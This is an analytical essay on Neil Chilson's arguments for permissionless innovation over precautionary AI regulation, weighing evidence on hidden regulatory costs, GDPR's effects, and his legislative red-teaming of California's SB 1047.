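# Neil Chilson's argument against the precautionary principle and for permissionless innovation in AI

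## Precaution and permission as two starting points for AI law

Neil Chilson is an American lawyer and computer scientist who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. He argues that people should be free to build and use AI systems without first asking a government for permission, and that the law should deal with harms once they occur or become likely. This approach is called permissionless innovation, and its best-known advocate is the policy analyst Adam Thierer. Chilson opposes the precautionary principle, under which possible serious harm justifies restricting an activity before anyone has proven the harm. American legislators have had many chances to choose between the two approaches. State legislatures were considering more than 700 AI bills by the end of February 2025, according to Chilson and Smith (2025), in *Comment on Request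 for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*.

Chilson began as a software developer at Alltel Information Systems. He holds a master's in computer science from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and a law degree from George Washington University, and he practised telecommunications law before entering government, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' profile *Neil Chilson*. In an interview in Issues in Science and Technology, *Neil Chilson Helps Turn Knowledge Into Benefits for Humanity*, he traced his interest in policy to graduate school in the years of music file-sharing, when he taught a class on computing ethics and got a cease-and-desist letter from a recording company. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, he advised acting chairman Maureen Ohlhausen and served as acting chief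 technologist. According to the Federalist Society's biography of him, he then worked at Stand Together, part of Charles Koch's philanthropic network, and at the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University before joining the Abundance Institute. His book *Getting Out of Control* (2021) is about leadership in complex systems, such as markets and societies, which in his view officials can influence but not fully control.

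### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The precautionary principle came to AI from environmental policy. Gulf Times' *A precautionary approach to artificial intelligence*, which argues for applying the principle to AI, traces its global adoption to the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. In its weak forms, the principle means only that uncertainty does not justify inaction. A regulator who suspects that a product injures people may act before scientists have worked out how, but the maker does not have to prove anything before selling it. In its strong forms, the innovator bears the burden of proving that the product is safe.

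*AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes a bill in the Hawaii legislature that included a strong form of the precautionary principle. The bill would require the state to take preventive action in the face of uncertainty, and anyone introducing an innovation would have to show that it does not cause harm. Regulation would be mandatory for any activity that posed a "substantial possible risk" to the environment or to people's health or safety, even if the evidence for that risk was "speculative". A new state office would decide whether and when companies could offer new AI tools to consumers.

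Under that passage, speculation is enough to impose a restriction, but only "affirmative proof of safety" can lift it. The drafters also wrote of balancing innovation against the well-being of residents, but the passage contains no rule for doing so. Reason describes the precautionary principle as a demand for proof that a product will never harm anyone anywhere. That is a hostile reading, but the bill's wording on the burden of proof does little to exclude it, because it doesn't qualify "harm" with a word such as "serious" or "likely".

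Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir complain that opponents of regulation treat all precaution as hostility to technology. In their white paper, summarised in Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, they call the choice between innovation and regulation a false one. Their example is the European Union's draft AI Act, which combined outright bans on a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, with voluntary codes of conduct for systems that did not count as high-risk. The Hawaii bill is evidence that critics did not invent the strong form of precaution. But Rosner and Bakir are right that refuting the Hawaii rule does not refute the case for regulators acting early on partial evidence without shifting the burden of proof.

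### Permissionless innovation as a default

The origin of the phrase "permissionless innovation" is unclear. Manne (2014), in *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"*, credited Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, but added that Cerf had private obstacles in mind rather than government regulation. Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute who wrote a book of that title, could not establish who used the phrase first. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), he defines it as the idea that the law should generally permit experiments with new technologies and business models "by default" and leave any problems to be addressed later, unless there is a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm to society.

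Thierer attaches five assertions to the definition:

1. Innovation is the most important single determinant of long-term human well-being.
2. People learn by trial and error, and that learning has real value.
3. Constraints on innovation should be a last resort.
4. Policy should rest on evidence of concrete harm and not on worst-case hypotheticals.
5. Where government does have to step in, flexible responses after the fact are almost always better than rigid rules in advance.

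The assertions about well-being and learning support the others. Someone who thought innovation mattered less, or that the mistakes people learn from in a given field do too much harm, would have little reason to give innovators the benefit of the doubt.

Five years later, Thierer applied the scheme to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He grants that many hybrid arrangements lie between the two principles, but he considers the crucial issue to be whether the law starts closer to a red light or a green one. He also frames this as whether the law presumes an invention guilty or innocent.

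The starting position matters for two reasons, even though evidence can shift it either way. The first is a reconstruction, not Thierer's own argument. When a technology is new, neither its developer nor its critics can prove much, so whoever carries the burden of proof tends to lose, whatever the truth turns out to be. Thierer himself gives the second reason, which is that engineers learn how a complex system fails, and how to repair it, mostly by using it. Prohibiting a technology by default therefore cuts off the evidence that could justify allowing it. Allowing it by default produces that evidence, but some of it comes from injuries, which is tolerable only where people can survive the harm and correct the fault.

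Thierer allows for that worry. He would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". In his view, autonomous weapons meet this test, and some police uses of algorithmic profiling may too. He calls the precautionary principle the right default for such cases. The scope of the exception depends on how the "or" is read. If one property is enough, even an unlikely catastrophe qualifies and much of the argument about advanced AI falls under the exception, but if several are required, very few harms qualify. Thierer's examples don't settle the question, and it is harder to settle because, as he concedes in his 2017 essay, neither camp has a widely shared definition of technological harm. He also admits there that the precautionary principle takes many forms and is often less rigid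 than its critics suggest.

### One product under both defaults

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that advises users whether to see a doctor based on their symptoms. Its early trials look good, but nobody yet knows how often it will miss a rare disease once a million people use it.

Under a rule like Hawaii's, speculative evidence that the chatbot might miss a diagnosis is enough to block its release until the company proves to the state office that it is safe. If the studies are inconclusive, it stays off the market. Under Thierer's default, the company can release the chatbot, and a critic who wants it withdrawn must make a compelling case that it does serious harm. The same inconclusive studies would leave it on sale, and patients who receive bad advice would have to turn to the courts or a consumer protection agency. A weak precautionary rule would fall between the two, letting a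 regulator require a warning label or a limited release based on early signs of harm, without waiting for proof of harm or requiring the company to prove safety.

Chilson's recommendations for medicine do not fully follow Thierer's definition of permissionless innovation. Chilson and Smith want the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate AI-powered medical devices but not the developers of the general-purpose models underlying them. A chatbot that legally counted as a medical device would therefore still be subject to FDA rules, including any requirement for advance approval, and the permissionless default would mainly protect the underlying model.

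He also admires an arrangement in Utah that fits neither default neatly. The state runs what it calls a learning laboratory, where a company unsure how existing regulation applies to its product can work out an agreement with the Department of Commerce. Chilson told Issues in Science and Technology that the first company to do so had an app to support teenagers' mental health. It assured the government about how it would proceed, and in return gained some confidence that it would not face penalties without notice. The department then drew on the experience to propose legislation on mental health apps, and the legislature adopted a form of it. Going to a regulator first is a kind of asking permission, but Utah's approach differs from Hawaii's because the state offered the meeting as an opportunity and made the general rule after a real case.

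### What the permissionless position leaves in place

Permissionless innovation leaves a role for law. Thierer observes that its advocates rarely call for abolishing any statute or agency, and that most of them use the phrase as shorthand for not rushing to regulate. Chilson accepts externalities as the textbook reason for regulation. A factory that pollutes a river imposes costs on other people rather than on its owner, so a rule may have to make the owner bear them.

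Chilson asks the people who want a new rule to justify it. He makes this demand most fully in Chilson and Rinehart (2023), *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, a submission to the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications. Under their test, would-be regulators must first identify a market failure, meaning a situation in which buyers and sellers left to themselves produce a poor result. They must then show that their remedy would improve matters and that its benefits exceed its costs, and they must design it to limit unintended consequences. This is Thierer's burden of proof in the language of welfare economics, except that Thierer requires serious harm, while Chilson and Rinehart set no minimum severity and allow that a *likely* market failure may be enough. A low-cost rule against a modest harm could therefore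 meet their test but not Thierer's.

Chilson does not belong with the accelerationists either, who want AI to advance as fast as possible and expect it to perfect human life. In the same interview he rejects both their utopia and the prediction of doom as "static visions", in which the world reaches some point and never changes again. He says people are problem-solvers and will find new problems whatever technology delivers. This argument works better against utopia than against doom. A society that keeps finding new problems cannot be perfect, but it could still fail to solve one that ends it, however many it has solved before.

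Chilson answers predictions of AI doom with a separate argument about evidence. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson (2026) reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superhuman AI would kill everyone and call for a halt to AI research. He replies that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and that they offer a chain of thought experiments instead. His reply depends mostly on who bears the burden of proof. Yudkowsky and Soares would have governments forbid anyone to hold more than eight state-of-the-art AI chips without oversight, and under Chilson's default they must prove that this rule is needed. A reader who starts from strong precaution would demand proof from the companies instead.

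### How Chilson came to the vocabulary

Chilson names the precautionary principle most plainly when he writes with Thierer. Chilson and Thierer (2022), in *The Coming Onslaught of "Algorithmic Fairness" Regulations*, titled one section "The Precautionary Principle Comes for AI". They opposed proposals to curb bias and other harms in automated systems, including formal certification of AI products and an "FDA for Algorithms". They argued that certification amounts to a permission slip and would reach nearly all computing, because an algorithm is any set of instructions that a computer follows. They also argued that nobody can judge the fairness of a machine-learning algorithm apart from the data it learns from, and that developers who release new versions every week or every day would have to wait for the certifier. They criticized Republicans as well, for bills to audit social media companies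 for political bias.

The complaint that AI bills are too broad applies to loosely worded bills, but not to one like SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

It is hard to say how much of the paper's language is Chilson's own. A notice at the front warns readers not to assume that either author holds every view in it. Of the 32 footnotes, six cite Thierer alone, one cites both men, and none cites Chilson alone. Thierer also promoted the paper more combatively than Chilson did. In *Tech Regulation Will Increasingly Be Driven Through the Prism of Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), he described talk of fairness as a rebranding effort by people who hoped to avoid constitutional scrutiny. The two men attacked "precautionary mandates" in a Bloomberg Government article, *Overregulating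 AI Will Disrupt Markets and Discourage Competition* (2023), but they allowed that some uses of AI call for reasonable safety rules, since software that drives a car carries different risks from software that writes Instagram posts. In testimony to a House committee in June 2026, Chilson (2026) cited a new article by the two of them on the idea of an "FDA for AI".

With other co-authors, Chilson mostly criticizes precautionary regulation without naming the precautionary principle. His 2023 submission with Will Rinehart is about the burden of proof throughout and never mentions the principle. The same is true of Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, on models whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to use. They ask the agency to begin from the "default position" that such openness has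 significant benefits compared to any risks, which restates Thierer's green light. By March 2025, Chilson was using the term "permissionless", though not "precautionary principle", in recommendations to the White House. He and Smith asked for an executive order declaring that the country should have a single regulatory regime for AI, "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led", and they cited his 2022 paper with Thierer among their sources against conflicting state laws.

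## The argument from hidden costs

Chilson's main reason for placing the burden of proof on regulators is cost. He expects AI to bring large benefits, and he thinks that rules which apply before any harm has occurred will delay or prevent some of them without anyone noticing. He makes the argument piecemeal, in testimony, agency comments and his newsletter. A reconstruction has five steps:

1. AI will bring large benefits in health, safety and income.
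2. Advance rules delay some of those benefits and prevent others.
3. Nobody can identify the people who lose out, so lawmakers undercount the loss.
4. Small and new firms bear the rules worst, which weakens competition and costs further innovation.
5. Anyone who proposes a rule should therefore have to show that it does more good than harm.

The third step owes most to Thierer. He told Congress's Joint Economic Committee in June 2024 that the way to explain AI's benefits is through opportunity costs, the innovation people would forgo under bad policy. According to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, he then listed causes of death in America, including heart disease (800,000 deaths a year) and cancer (600,000). AI might help prevent some of these deaths, but it doesn't follow that a given rule would cause any of them.

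In *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (2024), a newsletter post on SB 1047, Chilson also observes that legislators want to pass a statute so they can take credit for acting on a problem, and that their role is largely over once it passes. Voters have no comparable reason to thank a legislator for a product that reached them on time because a bill failed.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by allowing a harmful technology or by blocking a beneficial one. Suppose a chatbot advises people whether to see a doctor. If the regulator allows it and it misses a cancer, the patient can be identified, has a medical record and may hire a lawyer. If the regulator blocks it, someone it would have sent to a doctor in time may die of the same cancer, and nobody will connect the death to the rule. An official who fears blame will therefore lean towards blocking, even if both errors kill the same number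 of people.

Elementary decision theory shows what this does to the burden of proof. Let *p* be the probability that the technology is harmful, *H* the net harm that blocking prevents if it is, and *B* the benefit that blocking forfeits if it isn't. Blocking is the better bet when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm and the benefit are equally large, the regulator should block only when harm is more likely than not. If the harm is nine times the benefit, a probability of harm above 10 percent is enough to justify blocking. An official who sees only half of the benefit will set the threshold too low. When the harm and the benefit are equal, that official will block at 33 percent instead of 50.

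The argument from hidden costs is therefore a good reason to set the bar higher than a blame-averse official would, but how high still depends on *H*. The fifth step follows from the other four only if the possible harms are not vastly larger than the benefits, or if people can correct the harms in time. Thierer concedes this by making an exception for catastrophic and irreversible harms.

### Where Chilson's figures come from

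On April 1, 2025, Chilson asked a House subcommittee to imagine a future in which AI identifies cancer earlier with 99 percent accuracy, cuts administrative costs in health care by hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and reduces traffic accidents by up to 90 percent. He said the fall in accidents would save nearly 40,000 American lives and $190 billion a year. He also cited research in which AI raised workers' productivity by up to 43 percent in certain tasks, and a forecast of $19.9 trillion in global economic impact through 2030 (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *America's AI Moonshot*, hearing transcript, 2025). He referred members to his written statement for the research behind the health and traffic figures.

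Chilson's road figure of "nearly 40,000" is a little high even if everything goes as he hopes, because it is roughly the entire annual death toll. The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026) puts American road deaths from 2018 to 2024 at more than 278,000, or about 39,700 a year. If deaths fell in proportion to accidents, a 90 percent cut in accidents would prevent about 35,700 deaths a year.

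All these numbers describe what AI might achieve once people use it widely. The loss from a rule depends on how long it delays those benefits and whether something else would have delayed them anyway. In health care, something else may well be delaying them. Mello (2025), in *Supportive Structures for Healthcare AI Innovation and Adoption*, told another House subcommittee that the key problem in the American market is low uptake of AI, not stunted innovation, and that a lack of trust is a major reason for it. She accepts that poorly designed regulation can hinder innovation. But if she is right about trust, a rule that made hospitals more confident in AI could bring the benefits sooner, and Chilson's second premise would be false for that rule.

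As SB 1047 neared its final votes, Chilson predicted that it would "certainly" impose tens of millions of dollars in compliance and auditing costs. He also said it would "inevitably" delay the release of models above the bill's threshold, probably by three to six months, while companies prepared the paperwork. He gave no source or calculation for either number, and nobody can check them because Newsom vetoed the bill.

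A delay of several months would matter much more than the money. Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, put venture funding for AI startups at $131.5 billion in 2024, so a cost of $90 million would be less than 0.1 percent of one year's investment. But the delay is harder to believe, because companies can write a safety protocol while a model is still in training. Chilson noted that under the final text, developers would only have to send the state a copy, which undercuts the reading that they would have to wait for approval. He still thought an aggressive agency might try to make them wait.

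### Stigler and the protection of incumbents

For the fourth step, Chilson relies on the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms often shape regulation to keep rivals out. Consumers then pay higher prices for fewer choices under a law meant to protect them. Chilson adds that a rule can favour large firms even if they never lobbied for it, because compliance has fixed costs. For example, a hypothetical $10 million compliance programme would take up 10% of a company's budget if it spends $100 million a year, but 0.1% if it spends $10 billion.

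That arithmetic applies only to companies the rule covers. SB 1047's threshold exempted most startups from its direct duties. Chilson answered that a state board could redefine the threshold without clear limits, and that the bill would create risk for developers of open models and for everyone who relies on them.

Stigler's account of lobbying fits SB 1047 poorly. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that the Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by large technology companies, attacked the bill for forcing developers to "engage in speculative fiction". This opposition is evidence against the idea that incumbents were behind the bill. It does not prove that the bill was good for competition, because incumbents might oppose a rule that hurts them even if it hurts their rivals more.

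Chilson's evidence on competition can also be used against his argument. He cites a 2024 survey of the field covering 2,011 companies, 578 of them new since the previous edition, and notes that 11 developers reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 model that year. The Biden administration's executive order on AI was in force throughout 2024, yet Chilson says it put the industry on a path towards less innovation and less competition. He could reply that the order mostly started regulatory proceedings and that the damage would have come later. But in that case the figures show only that competition thrives under light regulation, not how much regulation would harm it.

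### A worked example

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses Chilson's road figure and the longer of his two delays.

Suppose driverless cars would eventually save 40,000 American lives a year, and a rule delays their adoption by six months. About 20,000 people would then die whom the cars would have saved without the delay. The total is the same if adoption is gradual, because delaying every stage by six months loses half a year of the final benefit, spread over the years of the roll-out.

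Suppose the delay also gives people time to reduce the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay breaks even if it lowers that probability by 20,000 / 8,000,000,000, or 1 in 400,000.

| Assumption | Lives lost to a six-month delay | Break-even cut in the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 lives a year, full adoption | 20,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 90 percent of the actual road toll | about 17,900 | about 1 in 450,000 |
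| Only half of driving becomes driverless | 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| Full adoption, plus a tenth of Thierer's heart disease and cancer deaths | 90,000 | about 1 in 89,000 |
| The rule does not affect cars or medicine | 0 | any cut at all |

The estimate of a rule's harm depends most on the assumption that the rule delays the technology. A bill on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, need not delay driverless cars at all. SB 1047's duties applied to models above a threshold of computing power, while vehicle regulators oversee driverless cars. Unless carmakers depended on a covered model, no road deaths could be attributed to the bill. Any benefits lost to such a bill would more plausibly be in research and medicine, where Chilson offers no estimate of lives lost per month of delay.

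The other side of the comparison depends almost entirely on the 8 billion figure. With a number that large, even a tiny reduction in risk outweighs tens of thousands of deaths, and nobody can measure a change of 1 in 400,000. The same calculation would justify delaying almost anything that someone could link to extinction, which is a good reason to distrust it as a guide to policy. It also works only if the delay reduces the risk. Three months of paperwork might not, and a delay that let a less careful developer take the lead could increase it. Whether the catastrophe is a real possibility is also disputed, but even someone who is sure that it is would need to show what the delay achieves.

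### What Europe's data protection law did

The best evidence that rules have hidden costs comes from outside AI. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Over a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2 percent.

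The economists argue that the lost apps included good ones, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. A developer launches an app when they guess that its revenue will exceed the cost of making it. If a law raises that cost, developers drop the projects with the weakest prospects, some of which would have been hits. Consistent with this, the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would lose 32 percent of the surplus they get from apps in the long run. That estimate excludes any value people place on the added privacy.

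This is a measurement of the third premise, but it has a serious flaw. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was purging its store at the same time. In December 2017 Google announced minimum technical standards for apps, and then carried out the store's first large-scale removal of outdated ones. The number of apps began to fall about eight weeks before GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed old apps, saw no similar drop in its store, even though GDPR applied there too. Google's stricter review of new apps could also explain part of the fall in entry.

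The Oxford researchers do not deny that GDPR made some apps unviable, and their objection does not apply to evidence that doesn't rely on counting apps in the store. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey relied on developers' own accounts and missed those who had left the business. Still, an app that someone built and never released is the kind of loss Chilson has in mind. The law very probably had hidden costs, though the headline figure of a third probably overstates them.

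Studies of investment support the same conclusion. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU with deals in the United States and the rest of the world, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reports that an early version of their work found a 17.6 percent relative fall in the number of EU deals. For companies up to three years old, the fall was only slightly larger, at 19 percent.

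The same economists, with Mario Leccese, later studied American investors in Europe. Using data from 2014 to 2019, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found a significant decline in investment, especially in newer and data-related ventures, in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*. Their sample held 97,717 deals, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. PPC Land's *How Europe's privacy gamble is costing billions in lost tech investment* reports that, relative to US ventures, the monthly number of EU deals with an American lead investor fell by 20.63 percent and the amounts invested by 13.15 percent. A revised version of the paper (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on Americans' withdrawal from leading deals and evaluating ventures.

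A comparison of this kind can exaggerate the loss. If an American fund moves a million dollars from Berlin to Boston, the gap between Europe and the American benchmark widens by two million, even though Europe has lost only one million and total world investment is unchanged. Europe's loss may still be enough for Chilson's argument, since he worries about American leadership as well as innovation in general.

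### Driverless cars and model releases under state rules

Driverless cars strongly support the first premise. *Driverless Cars Could Save 30,000 Lives a Year*, an advocacy newsletter from the Committee to Unleash Prosperity, reports that a peer-reviewed 2025 study of more than 50 million driverless miles on public roads found 80 percent fewer crashes than human drivers had on the same streets. The data came from Waymo, which operates the cars and has an interest in the result, but the gap is large. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so we would expect less than one death over 50 million miles of human driving, which is far too few to confirm a 90 percent reduction.

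Waymo built part of this record in California, where a company needs state permits to carry passengers without a driver. The state can also suspend those permits, as it did in October 2023 to Cruise, one of Waymo's rivals, after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian. A permit system is an advance rule, and it did not stop Waymo from showing that the technology works. The permits may have delayed the technology, and if so, people have died who would otherwise be alive. The Washington Examiner article makes this argument about two federal bills to support driverless cars, which failed after Congress passed up the chance to act in 2017. It concedes that the bills would not have prevented all 278,000 later deaths, but a serious estimate would have to include how many cars would have been ready, and when.

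California's SB 53 comes closest to testing Chilson's forecast about frontier models. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers have continued to release frontier models since then.

The continued releases under SB 53 show that a state can place some advance duties on frontier developers without halting releases. They do not refute Chilson's prediction of a three-to-six-month delay, because SB 53 is lighter than SB 1047, which would have added audits and a duty of reasonable care. SB 53 could also have delayed releases by a few weeks, which would be hard to spot in an industry that is speeding up for other reasons.

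### Whether precaution already counts both errors

A defender of weak precaution could accept most of this accounting without giving up the principle. The Rio Declaration, the best-known weak version, calls for "cost-effective measures", and judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires counting the benefits it prevents. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that cost-benefit analysis can itself favour precaution in some cases. It compares these cases to pandemics, where early action on poor data can cost far less than late action on good data because infections multiply while officials wait.

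Hidden costs are a much more serious objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the principle, taken literally, forbids both regulation and inaction, since either may lead to serious harm. If delaying a cancer treatment could cause serious harm, a regulator who wants to delay it would have to prove that the delay is safe.

Chilson would likely reply to the defender of weak precaution that officials who are free to count both errors will still count only the visible one unless they have to record the other. As a remedy, Chilson and Smith asked the White House to have the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal regulations, draw up a standard benefit-cost rubric for every federal AI rule. Officials would have to estimate compliance costs, productivity gains and the effects on competition and investment.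 They would also have to say which beneficial applications the rule might delay, deter or prevent, whether industry standards or liability could work as well, and whether the rule significantly reduces "empirical and significant risks".

A careful advocate of weak precaution would want much of this rubric, since regulators who used it would have to record the forgone benefits. But it sets a lower standard of evidence for benefits than for risks. A benefit counts if a rule *might* delay it, whereas a risk has to be empirical, which on a natural reading means that someone has already observed it. A regulator who followed the rubric to the letter would count an undiscovered cure but not a disaster that has yet to happen. A defender of weak precaution can fairly ask Chilson to count both speculative benefits and speculative risks, each weighted by its probability, or to count neither.

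## Abundance against control

In Chilson's view, officials who counted every forgone benefit might still fail to steer AI as they intended, and some would have aims of their own. Both doubts fit a contrast between abundance and control, reconstructed here from his book, the mission of his institute and his 2025 interview with Issues in Science and Technology.

Abundance here means prosperity that keeps growing because people are free to keep solving problems. The Abundance Institute wants emerging technologies to "perpetually expand widespread human prosperity", and Chilson told the interviewer that his main question is how to keep problem-solving robust in both culture and policy. Control is the attempt to steer a complex system from above. Chilson prefers influence, which changes people's incentives and leaves the outcome to them. A pollution tax is influence, a plan for what each factory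 must produce is control, and most AI rules fall between the two.

### What officials can know

Chilson became interested in complexity as a child through James Gleick's book *Chaos*, which fascinated him because a few lines of code could draw elaborate fractals. He learned from it that some systems are more than the sum of their parts, and that nobody can be sure how large an effect a small change will have. He says the same is true of society and government. People can influence such systems, he argues, but their control is limited, and believing otherwise can magnify the unintended consequences of their actions.

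He doesn't explain how the belief magnifies them. Perhaps an official who feels sure of the result applies a detailed rule to everyone at once, sees no need to check what happens, and answers each failure with another rule. His complaint about Colorado fits this explanation. He counts its AI law among the comprehensive state statutes modelled on privacy law or the EU's AI Act, and he thinks many of their drafters don't understand what the main effects will be.

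A textbook example from chaos theory shows how widely the argument applies. The rule *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*) turns any number between 0 and 1 into another such number. Applying it repeatedly from starting points of 0.2 and 0.2001 produces two sequences. The gap between them roughly doubles at each step, so after about 13 steps one sequence no longer helps predict the other. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only three or four steps.

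Both sequences, however, stay between 0 and 1. Someone who can't predict a system's path may still know its limits, and a regulator often needs only a limit. A speed limit reduces deaths even though no city can forecast its traffic car by car. Frequent correction also helps. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system on a regular path. Complexity is therefore a good reason to distrust a detailed plan that nobody revisits, but a poor one to reject a simple limit or a duty to report incidents, which gives officials the feedback they need to correct their mistakes.

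The argument also applies to developers. A company that releases a model to hundreds of millions of people is intervening in a complex system, and it can't foresee the results either. Chilson could answer that companies can't force anyone to use their products, and that many companies trying different things will make different mistakes that others can learn from. That answer is weaker when most products are built on the same few models.

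### What officials want

Chilson's other argument would hold even if officials could predict everything. It comes from public choice theory, which studies officials and legislators as people who respond to their own incentives. The people who apply a law have their own interests, so it may not do what its author wrote. He finds that engineers in particular expect a law to work like code.

To teach this, he runs sessions he calls legislative red teaming. In computing, a red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before an enemy does, and Chilson's teams do the same with bills. He brings together academics, technologists and students, and each takes a role such as a state attorney general, the head of an AI lab or the leader of a civil rights group. They write down the most self-interested motive a person in that role could have, then work out how to exploit a real bill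 to serve it. Chilson wants the exercise to improve the bill as well as educate the players.

In *Red Teaming AI Legislation* he says that red-teaming laws may matter even more than red-teaming software, because engineers can usually fix a model quickly while a legislature may take years to amend a statute. He also says that prosecutors build careers on successful cases, preferably against large companies, and can succeed without persuading a judge. Some file cases that will end long after they have changed jobs. More often the defendant settles because litigation is expensive, even if it believes the law is on its side. An overwhelming majority of the FTC's consumer protection cases end in settlement, usually with a consent order that binds the company to certain conduct for twenty years.

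### The red-teaming of SB 1047

Chilson applied the method to the final text of SB 1047. The bill required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", write a safety protocol to meet this duty, and submit statements of compliance. It did not specify the technical practices, because, in Chilson's view, no one, including the drafters, knew which ones would work.

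Chilson compared SB 1047 to an FTC consent order. Both combine a broad legal standard with audits, incident reports and record-keeping. But a consent order binds one company after the FTC has accused it of breaking the law, and its terms generally stay fixed. SB 1047 would have bound every developer above the threshold before any accusation, and a state agency could have changed the guidance on how to comply. He called the bill, in effect, a consent order for a whole industry presumed guilty.

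His first scenario takes place in 2030. A security company named MobHit sends out an update that stops millions of Californian computers from starting. A subcontractor's tool had used Clod, a model made by Anthropomorphic, to check the code. (The names parody Anthropic's Claude and CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.) The failure disrupts airlines and a power company and costs $400 million. One woman suffers severe kidney damage when her home dialysis machine stops working.

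An ambitious prosecutor targets Anthropomorphic because it is rich and famous, whereas MobHit did not develop the model and the subcontractor has little money. The prosecutor first searches all the company's safety filings for a missed requirement. If there is none, the case depends on whether the harm was severe enough and whether the company took reasonable care. The bill set a threshold of $500 million for damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but its definition of critical harm also covered other grave harms of "comparable severity", and the prosecutor argues that $400 million is comparable. The prosecutor's best evidence that the company did not take reasonable care is that the disaster happened.

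Chilson concludes that developers should expect prosecutors to pursue them after any serious incident, whatever the facts. He points out that plaintiffs in an ordinary lawsuit must present a legally sufficient claim before they can demand a company's documents, but under SB 1047 the state would already hold many of them.

His real-life parallel is Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC. A researcher had passed data from about 50 million profiles to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, against Facebook's terms. Chilson sees no evidence that this injured any user, and he thinks the FTC could bring its case only because Facebook was already under a consent order. The FTC, however, alleged that Facebook had deceived users about their control over their data. Still, the case supports his claim that a public scandal can lead to a very large penalty when a company is already under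 a compliance regime.

In the second scenario, nothing has gone wrong, but the officials in charge want to stop AI development. They could open an investigation into a developer's safety protocol as soon as they receive it, demand more information, and ask a court to halt work until the investigation ends. They could issue guidance that reasonable care rules out releasing open models. They could also recruit whistleblowers inside the companies, or try to use the auditing rules to restore what the legislature had taken out of the bill.

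Chilson conceded that the legislature had taken out a good deal, and that the final bill was "much less authoritarian" than the first versions. He listed these changes:

- The bill no longer created a Frontier Model Division, although a new board inherited many of its powers.
- No agency could invent arbitrary requirements for developers to meet before release.
- The bill no longer covered smaller models merely because they performed as well as the largest ones.
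- The criminal penalties and the fees on developers were gone.
- The bill did better at assigning responsibility for uses outside a developer's control.

He also thought the new wording on reasonable care gave developers at least a possible legal way to escape blame. He said supporters had dismissed many of the worries behind these amendments as fanciful.

The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, argued that it required the largest developers to do the safety testing they had already publicly promised. Supporters also stressed that it did not create strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. The amended text reserved its main civil penalties for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. That limit does little against the first scenario, but it weakens the second, since without such harm or threat an official could have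 sought only an injunction, not those penalties.

A court might well also have rejected the prosecutor's theory. MobHit's update was a blunder, not an attack, and the court could have found that the harm was neither comparable to the listed harms nor Anthropomorphic's fault. Chilson's best reply is that few such cases reach a verdict.

Chilson's scenarios are worst-case hypotheticals about the state, the kind of reasoning that Thierer rejects when it is about AI. Chilson admits that some may seem improbable, and answers that red teams routinely consider edge cases. That is a fair defence of red teaming, but people who imagine disasters caused by AI can make the same defence. A red team can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether the law would still do more good than harm.

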